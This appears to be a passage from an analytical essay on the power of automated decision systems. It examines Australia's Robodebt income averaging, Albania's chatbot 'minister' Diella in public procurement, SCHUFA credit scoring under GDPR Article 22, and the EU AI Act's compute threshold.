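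Robodebt gave most of this work to software. The Federal Court judge Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, described the same sequence as the Royal Commission:

1. The software compared the employer's figure with the earnings the person had reported.
2. If the two differed, it sent a letter telling the person to confirm or update the information by a deadline.
3. If the person did not answer, sent too little evidence or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given.
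4. If the result implied that the person had received too much benefit, the software sent a notice of debt, and the department could add a 10% penalty.
5. If the person did not pay, the department could deduct the money from current benefits, take it from a tax refund or bank account, or send in debt collectors.

The second step shifted the burden of proof. Officers had needed evidence that someone owed money, but now recipients had to show that they owed nothing, for periods up to five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since closed, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

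The department also left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to force people to respond online. Many never saw the letter because they had moved. Others logged on and confirmed the annual figure, which was correct, but were not warned that the software would use their answer to calculate a debt. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people had made contact, so the department could have expected averaging to become the usual method. By late January 2017, it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

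### How averaging creates a false debt

Mia is an invented recipient of a simplified benefit that pays $500 a fortnight. Claimants can earn $100 a fortnight before the benefit is reduced, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. Mia works for the first half of the tax year and earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or $26,000. She then loses her job, claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Her former employer reports the right total to the tax office but states the period as the whole tax year, which the rules allow.

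| Per fortnight | First half of the year (in work) | Second half of the year (on benefit) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit Mia received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | No claim | $50 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |

The software divides $26,000 by 26 and gets $1,000 a fortnight. That income would have reduced Mia's benefit by $450, half of the $900 above the free amount, so she appears to have been overpaid by $450 in each of 13 fortnights. This makes a debt of $5,850, and the penalty raises it to $6,435. She received $6,500 in benefits, so the government is reclaiming all but $65 of that money, even though she owes nothing.

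The employer's total and Mia's reports are both true, and the error comes from assuming that she earned the same amount every fortnight. If the employer had given the dates she worked, the software would have assigned her no earnings in the second half of the year and found no debt. Exact dates would not always help a casual worker, whose pay can change from one fortnight to the next. A contributor to the tax-policy site Austaxpolicy who wrote about averaging in 2017 remembers thinking then that Centrelink couldn't possibly have done this.

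### What the scheme took and what it cost

A trial in mid-2016 involved around 1,000 people. From September, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, so the software started as many reviews each week as officers had previously done in a year. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts or notifying people of them.

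Murphy put the unlawful claims at at least $1.763 billion, an average of about $4,100 per person. The government recovered about $751 million of this from about 381,000 people. In 2020 it promised to refund the money and cancel the unpaid amounts.

The refunds did not cover interest or distress, and recipients had already brought a class action. Murphy approved a settlement of $112 million in 2021, remarking that there was little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. These supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were.

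The case ended in June 2026, when Beach (2026) approved a second settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government will pay up to $548.5 million on top of the first settlement, including up to $475 million in compensation. Most eligible claimants can choose between a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750 and an individual assessment, which may bring them more. Beach noted many documented cases of deaths connected to a Robodebt claim, and the settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death.

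Beach awarded the litigation funder $35 million. The funder has since gone to the appeals court over its payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). About 125,000 people are due compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. A law to protect their payments from tax and income tests, the *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (OPAX, 2026), passed in September.

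The scheme also led to unplanned spending and staffing. The government had expected a package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. But the online platform worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to handle enquiries, and it hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help repair the process.

### The dimensions of its power

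The scheme's base included the tax and welfare records, the department's system for collecting debts, and most people's assumption that a government demand is lawful. Its means were the letter, the averaging rule, the notice of debt and the deductions. Its scope was narrow, since it could determine only whether someone had to repay past benefits, and how much. Its domain was very large and grew as the government added more tax years.

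The software had more power over people who could not respond to the letter. If it calculated a debt for someone like Mia, who never saw the letter, she was almost certain to be given one. If it found no discrepancy, she would hear nothing, because no officer was checking her file independently. The difference between the probabilities of a debt in these two cases was close to 1. The difference was smaller for people who could produce payslips, since they could still change the result.

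Some of the 76% of people with averaged debts might have faced a debt under the old procedure too, so this figure does not measure degree. There cannot have been very many such people, because officers had reviewed only about 20,000 files a year and not every review ended in a debt.

Harsanyi's addition to Dahl's list, the cost of refusing, explains much of the scheme's power. To resist, a person had to find old payslips, submit them through a website that sometimes broke down, and work out how the department had calculated the debt, which the notice did not explain. Appealing to a tribunal also took confidence and time. Doing nothing was easier at first, but it led to a debt and possibly a penalty. The Royal Commission concluded that some people undoubtedly paid money they did not owe because they could not prove otherwise.

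### Four years without a lawful basis

The government had warnings before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing that the minister, Scott Morrison, signed in February 2015 stated that the plan would need new legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in March stated that no new legislation would be needed, left out averaging, and falsely claimed that the government would keep assessing income in the same way.

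Recipients could appeal their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. By the end of May 2017 the tribunal had rejected income averaging in about 29 cases. The department corrected each applicant's debt as ordered but kept using averaging for everyone else. The department could have sought a binding ruling by appealing, but did not. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them.

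The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in 2017 and criticised the department for shifting complicated fact-finding onto individuals, according to The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017). But the Ombudsman also accepted that the scheme's rules followed the law, after officials gave a misleading account of the earlier legal advice. Ministers then used the Ombudsman's report to defend Robodebt. In 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but the department that requested the advice never had it finalised.

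The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017, when it was already apparent that the scheme was probably illegal. About four-fifths of the reviews came after that. In its response to the inquiry, the Australian Government cited figures of 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards.

Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In Masterton's case the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the proceedings without a ruling. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who concluded in September that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, and it consented to a court declaration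 that Amato's debt was invalid.

In strict legal terms, the notices had no power, because the court declared that decisions based only on averaging were "not validly made" and so created no duty to pay. The scheme still took $751 million from 381,000 people. A person who ignored an invalid debt could lose a tax refund just as if the debt had been valid, and had to go to a tribunal or court to get it back. Tumin and Edelmann treat authority and legitimacy as conditions for turning capability into power. By that standard Robodebt had little power, which is hard to accept given how much money it took from people.

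The tribunal could correct only one debt at a time, and the Ombudsman could only investigate and report. A court ruling put the averaging rule itself at risk, along with every debt based on it. The Royal Commission therefore recommended a clear route to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, publication of the rules and algorithms for independent scrutiny, and a body to audit such systems. The government accepted the recommendations, some only in principle. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that the reforms better protect individual rights but do little about the structural causes of such failures.

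### Was the power the government's alone?

People ignored legal advice and misled the Cabinet, so it is reasonable to object to attributing power to the formula. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. Lazar's test supports the objection, because under it, software that applies a fixed rule under someone else's control is a tool. The government held the power and is responsible for how it used it.

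But the objection leaves open how much of that power depended on the software. The original plan was for 866,857 reviews, which would have taken officers 43 years at 20,000 a year. The department could have hired more officers, but its savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Without automation, it would probably have had to choose between a much smaller scheme and a much more expensive one.

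The figure of 43 years overstates the software's contribution because it assumes officers would have kept making all the old checks. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of Robodebt, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data if a person did not respond. Officers who skipped the call to the employer could have processed far more than 20,000 files a year. Staff could apply the unlawful rule by hand, and even the automated scheme eventually required thousands of hours of human work.

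The software also changed which people the department pursued. When each review took an officer's time, the department had reason to pick the files most likely to show a large overpayment. Once a letter cost almost nothing, it could pursue people whose records gave much weaker grounds for suspicion. The Royal Commission doubted whether some of the debts were large enough to cover the cost of recovering them. An officer who opened Mia's file might have noticed that she started claiming benefits just after her wages stopped, and asked her about it before sending a demand for $6,435.

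## Albania's AI minister and the gap between title and power

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot called Diella as a member of his cabinet. More than a year later, Diella has played no known part in awarding a public contract. By contrast, the software behind Australia's Robodebt scheme had no title, but the government used it to take money from hundreds of thousands of people.

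Rama unveiled Diella on 11 September along with the human ministers of his fourth government. The Express Tribune's *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025) reports that Diella was to manage and award all public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts. Corruption in these contracts is a major obstacle to Albania joining the European Union. Rama promised tenders "100 percent free of corruption". Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* (2025) reports that he recommended Diella because it needs no pay and has no cousins. The ministries would hand over their tender decisions step by step.

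### Not a minister in law

Albania's president appoints its ministers, but he never appointed Diella. Article 2 of the 12 September decree reappointing Rama made him responsible for creating and running the "virtual minister". DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Article 100 of the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that a minister must be accountable to citizens and that an algorithm cannot be.

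Diella also did not go through the procedure for appointing ministers. In an earlier dispute over a foreign minister, the Constitutional Court held that the prime minister, parliament and the president share responsibility for appointments, and that an appointment should guarantee that the minister has the qualities the constitution requires (Exit News, *Constitutional Court Upholds President's Refusal to Appoint Foreign Minister*). Nobody checked whether Diella had these qualities. When parliament met on 18 September, Rama used his own speaking time to play a video in which Diella's avatar said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* quotes him explaining that the decree made Diella part of his responsibilities.

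Thirty-nine opposition deputies asked the Constitutional Court to strike out Article 2 and a sentence in the decree that appointed the cabinet. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given Rama a responsibility with no basis in the constitution. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. Its statement, which Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) prints, considers three grounds for hearing the case:

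- The court can review general rules, but the disputed wording affected only the prime minister and created no new powers or bodies.
- It can settle disputes over powers between branches of government, but the deputies were not a party to such a dispute and it did not directly harm them.
- It can examine whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but here there was no official to examine.

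The court gave its full reasons on 9 November. According to the extracts in Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), Diella is a program without legal capacity and is neither a minister nor a ministry, so the rules on who may be a minister do not apply to it. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

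The deputies lost, but the court agreed with them on the main point, that Albania has no AI minister. It also held that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. The ruling settles who has the right to decide, but it does not prevent an official with that right from approving whatever the tool recommends.

Responsibility stays with people and public bodies. The actor Anila Bisha sued the Council of Ministers over the avatar's use of her face and voice, according to Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). The government denies misusing her likeness. Who would be held responsible for a mistake in a particular tender is less clear. Rama is responsible for running the system, but an official would presumably sign the contract. The Albanian civil-society organisations KShH and SCiDEV (2025) found that the country's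 official guidance on AI is not binding and provides no mechanism for supervision or liability.

### What Diella has done so far

The government launched Diella in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the portal where Albanians apply for official documents. By September, officials credited it with helping to issue about 36,600 documents and provide nearly 1,000 services, according to Particle.news' *Albania Appoints AI 'Minister' Diella to Run Public Tenders*. These figures count activity, not power over outcomes. If the portal would have issued the same birth certificate without Diella, it at most saved the applicant some time, and its power over the outcome was zero by Dahl's measure.

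A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella made decisions, and an IT specialist it interviewed called the system "just a chatbot". By August 2026 the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has since set a target of autumn 2027 for bringing AI into procurement.

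In November 2026 Rama presented a new model of procurement, in which a central purchasing body will plan and run tenders for the ministries. His speech is in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government page whose introduction promises that decisions will remain human. Rama nevertheless gave Diella a part in most of the process:

- It will open a virtual file on each business, drawing on more than 40 public registers, so that companies no longer have to collect certificates before they bid.
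- It will supervise the drafting of technical specifications, which set out what the government wants to buy and which suppliers qualify.
- It will supervise the calculation of price ceilings, the most that the government will pay.
- It will supervise the examination and evaluation of bids.

Rama also expects AI to analyse risks and help draft the tender documents. A second assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. Rama's word "supervise" could mean anything from checking for missing pages to writing the specification. He said the government was ready to start building the system, so most of this is still a plan. The plan gives Diella less power than he promised in 2025, when he said it would award the contracts itself, but far more than it has had so far.

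### The investigation of the agency that built it

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella and runs e-Albania. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that the agency's director and deputy director were put under house arrest in December 2025, in an operation by Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors. The prosecutors allege that both belonged to a criminal group that rigged the agency's tenders in favour of chosen companies. They also allege that members of the group threatened competitors into withdrawing their appeals, and that officials took kickbacks.

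None of this has been proved, though the investigation did lead to the arrests, and the authorities have ordered the seizure of more than 40 million euros in assets. Prosecutors had indicted nobody by August 2026, and the contracts for developing Diella were not among the suspect tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The High Court later replaced the former director's house arrest with a travel ban and a duty to report to the police twice a month. She was still under investigation in October, as Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK* reports.

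Whether or not the accusations are proven, people choose the system's data and settings. The political scientist Lutfi Dervishi warned in Arab News that, if a corrupt administration supplied manipulated data, Diella would "merely legitimize old corruption with new software". A scoring tool might also achieve little on its own against a scheme like the one alleged. It could evaluate every bid perfectly and still not help a company whose owner has withdrawn an appeal under threat.

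### Authority, legal power and influence

Diella has no formal authority. Under the November plan, Rama still has the authority to run it, and public bodies still have the authority to award contracts.

Diella has no legal power either. A program without legal capacity cannot commit the Albanian state to a purchase, so an official with that authority must sign the contract. If the official signs a bad contract on Diella's recommendation, any legal effect it has comes from the official's signature.

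Nobody has documented Diella having any de facto influence over tenders, but it did affect what parliament argued about. The opposition disrupted the session on 18 September, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that opposition politicians ended up debating an avatar instead of the government's legitimacy or programme. But Rama decided to play the video, so this was his influence, exercised through AI.

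Although Diella's title confers no authority, it could give the system more influence once officials start working with it, by making its rankings riskier to reject. Suppose a procurement officer thinks the system's top-ranked bid is a poor one. The prime minister has promised that Diella will make tenders incorruptible, and prosecutors are investigating officials who allegedly favoured certain companies. The officer may have to explain picking another bid, but could justify following the ranking by citing the system.

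### How it could control the agenda while people sign

The officer in that example at least has several bids to choose from. A system that drafts specifications can remove options before anyone compares them, which is the kind of power Bachrach and Baratz accused Dahl of missing. Suppose a ministry wants 40 ambulances and ten companies could supply them:

| Stage | What the system contributes | What an official signs | Companies left |
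|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Nothing | The order to buy 40 ambulances | 10 |
| Specification | A draft requiring a repair workshop in every region | The specification | 4 |
| Price ceiling | A limit of €3.1 million, based on past prices | The budget | 3 |
| Business records | A register entry showing an unpaid tax bill | The list of eligible bidders | 2 |

The third company paid its tax bill last week, but the register is out of date. When companies collected their own certificates, its staff might have noticed the error before bidding, but under the new model they might learn of it only when their bid is rejected. They would then have to show that an official record was wrong, as people who received Robodebt letters did.

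Two bids remain. Bid A costs €2.8 million and scores 70 out of 100 for quality, and bid B costs €3.0 million and scores 90. The price score is the lowest price divided by the bid's own price, times 100, so A gets 100 and B gets 93.3. If price counts for 80% and quality for 20%, A wins by 94.0 to 92.7. If the weights are 60% and 40%, B wins by 92 to 88. The winner depends on the weights that came with the draft, even though the evaluation committee can check every sum and find no mistake.

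Officials signed at every stage, and the committee may have discussed the two bids at length. An auditor who checked only how often the committee departed from the system's evaluation would learn nothing about the eight companies that dropped out earlier. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* expected Diella to decide, at least in part, which bids win, but a system could have a large effect on the final choice without taking part in it.

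A ministry official or hired consultant who drafts a specification has the same control over it. But a consultant who likes regional workshops affects a few tenders, whereas a central system with the same default could exclude the same small suppliers from tenders across the government. It would also give great influence to whoever sets the default. A standard draft may still be an improvement, because it leaves less room to tailor a tender to a friend's company. Officials might also rewrite the drafts so thoroughly that the system has little effect.

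### Records that would reveal its influence

The government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable. Since officials are to make the decisions, the audit trail needs to cover the drafts and recommendations that come before them. The most useful records would be:

- every draft specification and price ceiling, beside the version that officials published, with the time and author of each change;
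- the committee members' own scores, entered before they see the system's, and their final scores;
- how often officials depart from the system's evaluations, in whose favour, and whether they have to justify it;
- the weights and settings in force for each tender, and who last changed them;
- every company rejected because of a register entry, and every entry that later proved wrong;
- the number of bidders in each tender, and the appeals that companies file and withdraw.

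GRC Report's *AI Agent vs. Brown Envelope* also recommends that the government lock the scoring rules before anyone opens the bids and publish enough data for journalists to recalculate the scores.

The rate at which officials depart from the evaluation would be easy to publish, but readers could easily misinterpret it. As with the loan tool, officials may agree with an evaluation that did not influence them, and the committee's earlier scores would help show when this happened. Officials may also follow the evaluation because the specification has left only one bidder, so readers need the number of bidders to interpret the rate.

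According to Rama's speech, 23% of Albanian public contracts received only one bid in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. If the system's drafts were too restrictive, the Albanian share should rise above this baseline after they came into use. It could also rise because suppliers went out of business. Having some ministries adopt the system a year before others, and comparing the two groups, would help the government distinguish between these causes.

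In a small experiment that could start sooner, two teams of officials would write specifications for the same past purchases, one starting from Diella's drafts and the other from a blank page. The government could then count how many companies would have qualified under each version.

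## The SCHUFA credit score and when a score becomes a decision

Albanian officials will sign the contracts that Diella's drafts help to shape. German banks likewise decide whom to lend to, but they often consult a score from SCHUFA, a private company with data on more than 68 million people. Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, describes it as the country's largest and most influential credit agency. SCHUFA groups each person with others who have similar characteristics and uses the group's past behaviour to estimate how likely the person is to repay. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled on whether that estimate was only information for the bank or already a decision about the person.

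### A refusal that nobody had to explain

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. The person can then ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and, at least in the contract and consent cases, for a human to step in.

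The rules work well if one organisation both processes the data and decides, but a credit score involves two. The agency calculates the score automatically, but the bank refuses the loan. A bank employee may have looked at the file first, so the refusal may not be fully automated. The bank also cannot explain the score, because it does not know how the agency calculated it. The lawyer Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls this "organised irresponsibility".

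A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. In 2018 she complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint. She challenged the rejection in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

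### The three conditions

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), in case C-634/21, divides Article 22(1) into three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.
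3. The decision must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU accepted this as enough.

The court concluded that an agency makes an automated decision by calculating a score if a lender "draws strongly" on that score to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

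The court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision and the score were merely a preparatory act. The agency would escape Article 22, even though its automated calculation had significantly affected the borrower. The borrower could not demand an explanation from the agency, because it would not have decided anything, and the bank generally would not have the information to give one. The court rejected this reading because it would make Article 22 easy to circumvent.

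Under the ruling, Article 22 prohibited SCHUFA's scoring wherever lenders drew strongly on it, unless an exception applied. The Wiesbaden court thought that only a German law on scoring could provide an exception, but it doubted the law's validity because the law regulated how companies used scores, not how agencies produced them. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the law was valid.

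### A test of influence

Whether a bank "draws strongly" on the score is a test of de facto influence. The judgment did not change the bank's formal authority or legal power. The score counts as a decision because of how banks use it, and the same score sent to a bank that ignored it would not be an automated decision under Article 22. SCHUFA's compliance with the law therefore depends partly on how its customers behave.

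As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders use scores and did not investigate this itself. Within days of the judgment, Hoffmann (2023) observed in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“* that the court had left open when a score stops having a decisive influence and how anyone could prove it.

Refusal rates seem the obvious proof. Suppose two invented banks, Aller and Weser, both use a cut-off of 600 points and each receive 1,000 applications. Their records are identical:

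| Score | Applications | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 600 | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| 600 or above | 800 | 80 | 10% |

Both banks refuse low scorers "in almost all cases", so the score predicts refusal very well, and neither bank often makes exceptions for people below the cutoff. But the score might not cause the refusals, because people with low scores also tend to have more debts and lower incomes, which a bank can see for itself.

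Suppose Aller examines payslips and existing loans carefully, and would have refused 170 of the 200 low scorers without the score. Weser looks at little besides the score, and would have refused only 40 without it. The score therefore causes 20 more refusals at Aller and 150 more at Weser. Dahl's basic measure of power compares how likely an outcome is with and without the influence. By this measure, the score's power to get low scorers refused is 0.10 at Aller (0.95 − 0.85) and 0.75 at Weser (0.95 − 0.20).

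Comparing applicants close to the cut-off can help tell the two banks apart. Somebody with 595 points is probably much like somebody with 605, so a sudden change in the refusal rate at 600 is likely to come from the cut-off. Suppose each bank has 50 applicants with 590 to 599 points and 50 with 600 to 609. Aller refuses 40 of the first group and 36 of the second, a difference of 8 percentage points. Weser refuses 45 of the first group and 6 of the second, a difference of 78 percentage points.

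This comparison is much better evidence, but it only covers people near the cut-off. An applicant with 300 points may have three unpaid loans and little chance of getting a loan anywhere. The comparison also cannot show how large the difference must be before a lender draws "strongly" on a score, since the court gave no figure. It also does not settle whether the power is SCHUFA's or Weser's. If Weser lowered its cut-off to 590, most of the 45 people it refused just below the current one would probably get their loans, although SCHUFA would have changed nothing.

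The legal test also differs from Dahl's because it depends on whether the bank relied on the score, not on whether the score changed the outcome. If Aller's software refuses everyone below 600 before an employee opens the payslips, Aller draws strongly on the score even for the 170 people it would have refused anyway. Reliance is the better test for a right to an explanation, since a person who lost a loan because of a score needs to know whether the data behind it were right, even if their payslip would have led to the same answer.

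### How German courts handled the proof

German courts soon disagreed about what a borrower had to show. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes three regional courts that made proof fairly easy. Leipzig required only an abstract risk that the score would be decisive. Bamberg relied on letters from banks and the fact that companies pay for scores, and awarded the claimant 1,000 euros. Bayreuth presumed that the score had a determining influence unless SCHUFA could show otherwise, and awarded 3,000 euros. It thought a bad SCHUFA result would almost always cause a refusal in highly automated mass business, though other factors might count for more in large loans. SCHUFA announced appeals against all three rulings.

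The higher regional courts required proof of the score's role in the particular refusal. In July 2025 the Munich court held that a claimant could not get an order against scoring without identifying a decision that rested mainly on the score (OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025)). Several of these courts also noted that lenders must by law consider income and other circumstances. A refused borrower cannot see how the bank weighed these factors, so the required proof was very hard to provide.

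Germany's Federal Court of Justice lowered it on 21 October 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a man who had received a letter with a table of the scores SCHUFA had sent to companies over the previous year. For enquiries from the same bank, his estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why.

The court held that a borrower is entitled to an explanation only if a company decided mainly on the basis of the score. To establish this, the borrower has to show only that the agency sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision about a contract followed soon after. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless the agency casts doubt on this. It applied this presumption even though banks are legally required to assess borrowers independently, because that duty does not show how much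 weight they give the score in practice.

Timing is weak evidence about any one refusal. All 270 people refused by Aller could invoke the presumption, including the 80 with good scores, but the score made the difference for only 20 of the 270. At Weser it made the difference for 150 of 270. The presumption is still a reasonable rule for deciding who must find the evidence, because SCHUFA can ask its customers how they used a score, for instance whether it was above their cut-off, while the borrower usually has only a refusal letter.

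The man has not yet won, because the court set aside the earlier judgment in his favour and sent the case back to Dresden for the judges there to examine whether a score had in fact harmed him. Hubrig welcomes the easier proof but objects that people are allowed to look into the calculation only after losing a loan or a flat, not beforehand.

### One minute in Austria

Borrowers rarely have evidence as good as the evidence in a 2025 Austrian case. According to the data-protection site datenschutz-notizen, a consumer applied online to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. The supplier confirmed the application and rejected it about a minute later. The Austrian data protection authority reconstructed the process and found that no human had taken part. The supplier had used a score from the credit agency KSV1870 as a decisive criterion.

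The authority found that both companies had taken an automated decision. The supplier could rely on the exception for contracts, but no exception covered KSV1870, because it had no contract with the consumer, no law authorised its scoring and the consumer had not consented. The authority prohibited KSV1870 from calculating scores about this consumer for automated decisions without consent. It also found that both companies had failed to give the consumer enough information.

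Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros in September 2025. The company had rejected credit card applications automatically and answered people who asked for the reasons with standard phrases. Its own system had made the rejections without human intervention, so nobody needed to measure how strongly a lender relied on someone else's score.

In June 2026, Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), applied the CJEU's test in a dispute over access to information. The appellant had questioned whether it was enough that it might "somehow, somewhere, at some time" have contributed to an automated decision. The court replied that profiling is itself a decision if it largely guides what a third party does and so significantly affects the person profiled.

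### What the borrower may learn

A borrower subject to an automated decision has a right to understand it. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises case C-203/22, in which an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled in February 2025 that the explanation given to the customer must enable them to understand and challenge the decision. The explanation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, as quoted by datenschutz-notizen.

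A company does not have to hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. If it thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the interests on both sides, as the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains. The CJEU also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much different data would have changed the result. For example, a borrower might learn that closing one credit card would have raised the score from 590 to 610. This would show what determined the score, but not how strongly the bank relied on it.

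On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a new scoring method that uses twelve criteria and is intended to be easier to follow. The consumer federation vzbv (2026) has collected complaints from people whose rating fell from "very good" or "excellent" to "good", "acceptable" or "sufficient". Some saw no change in their finances that could explain the drop. One complainant had more than 300,000 euros available at any time.

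A clearer score can have as much influence as an obscure one. But the reform offers an unusual chance to measure that influence, because it changed people's scores while their finances stayed the same. SCHUFA has been introducing the new score in stages, so if lenders adopted it at different times, researchers could compare how often similar applicants were refused under the old and new scores. They would have to account for lenders that changed their cut-offs at the same time.

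### A German rule that does not depend on influence

§ 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act has governed scoring since 20 November 2026. It uses the exception for decisions that a law authorises. The version in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) permits scoring but bars agencies from using a person's name, age, sex, address, social media data or bank transactions, and from scoring children. The data they do use must be demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method.

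On request, the agency must disclose the data and criteria it used, the weights of those that affect the score most, how meaningful the particular score is, and who received it. People may also contest a decision based on a score and have a human decide.

These duties apply to scores meant for decisions about contracts, and to credit agencies' scores that take debts into account. The borrower does not have to show that a lender drew strongly on the score, or that any lender refused a loan. For people in Germany, this answers much of Hubrig's objection. It also avoids the problem of measuring a score's influence, because its purpose is much easier to establish.

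The protection has two weak points. The exceptions for contracts and consent remain, and members of the opposition party AfD predicted that borrowers would consent to wider use of their data in return for better terms. The right to a human decision may also achieve little at a bank like Weser if the employee has only the score to go by. Before the law passed, PayTechLaw was unsure whether it would comply with EU law.

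In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The draft sets out when organisations may make automated decisions, instead of starting, as the current article does, from a right not to be subject to them. It also makes clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would help lenders that reject applicants automatically, but would do less for a credit agency that, like KSV1870, has no contract with the applicant. Germany's § 37a still refers to the existing right.

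### The AI Act's computing threshold and its list of uses

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has two tests, and only the second depends on how people use a model. The first applies to general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks. The Act presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Its developer then has to test it for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

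Engineers often estimate the number of operations with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with 70 billion parameters, which is below the threshold, and about 3.6 × 10²⁵ for one with 400 billion, which is above it.

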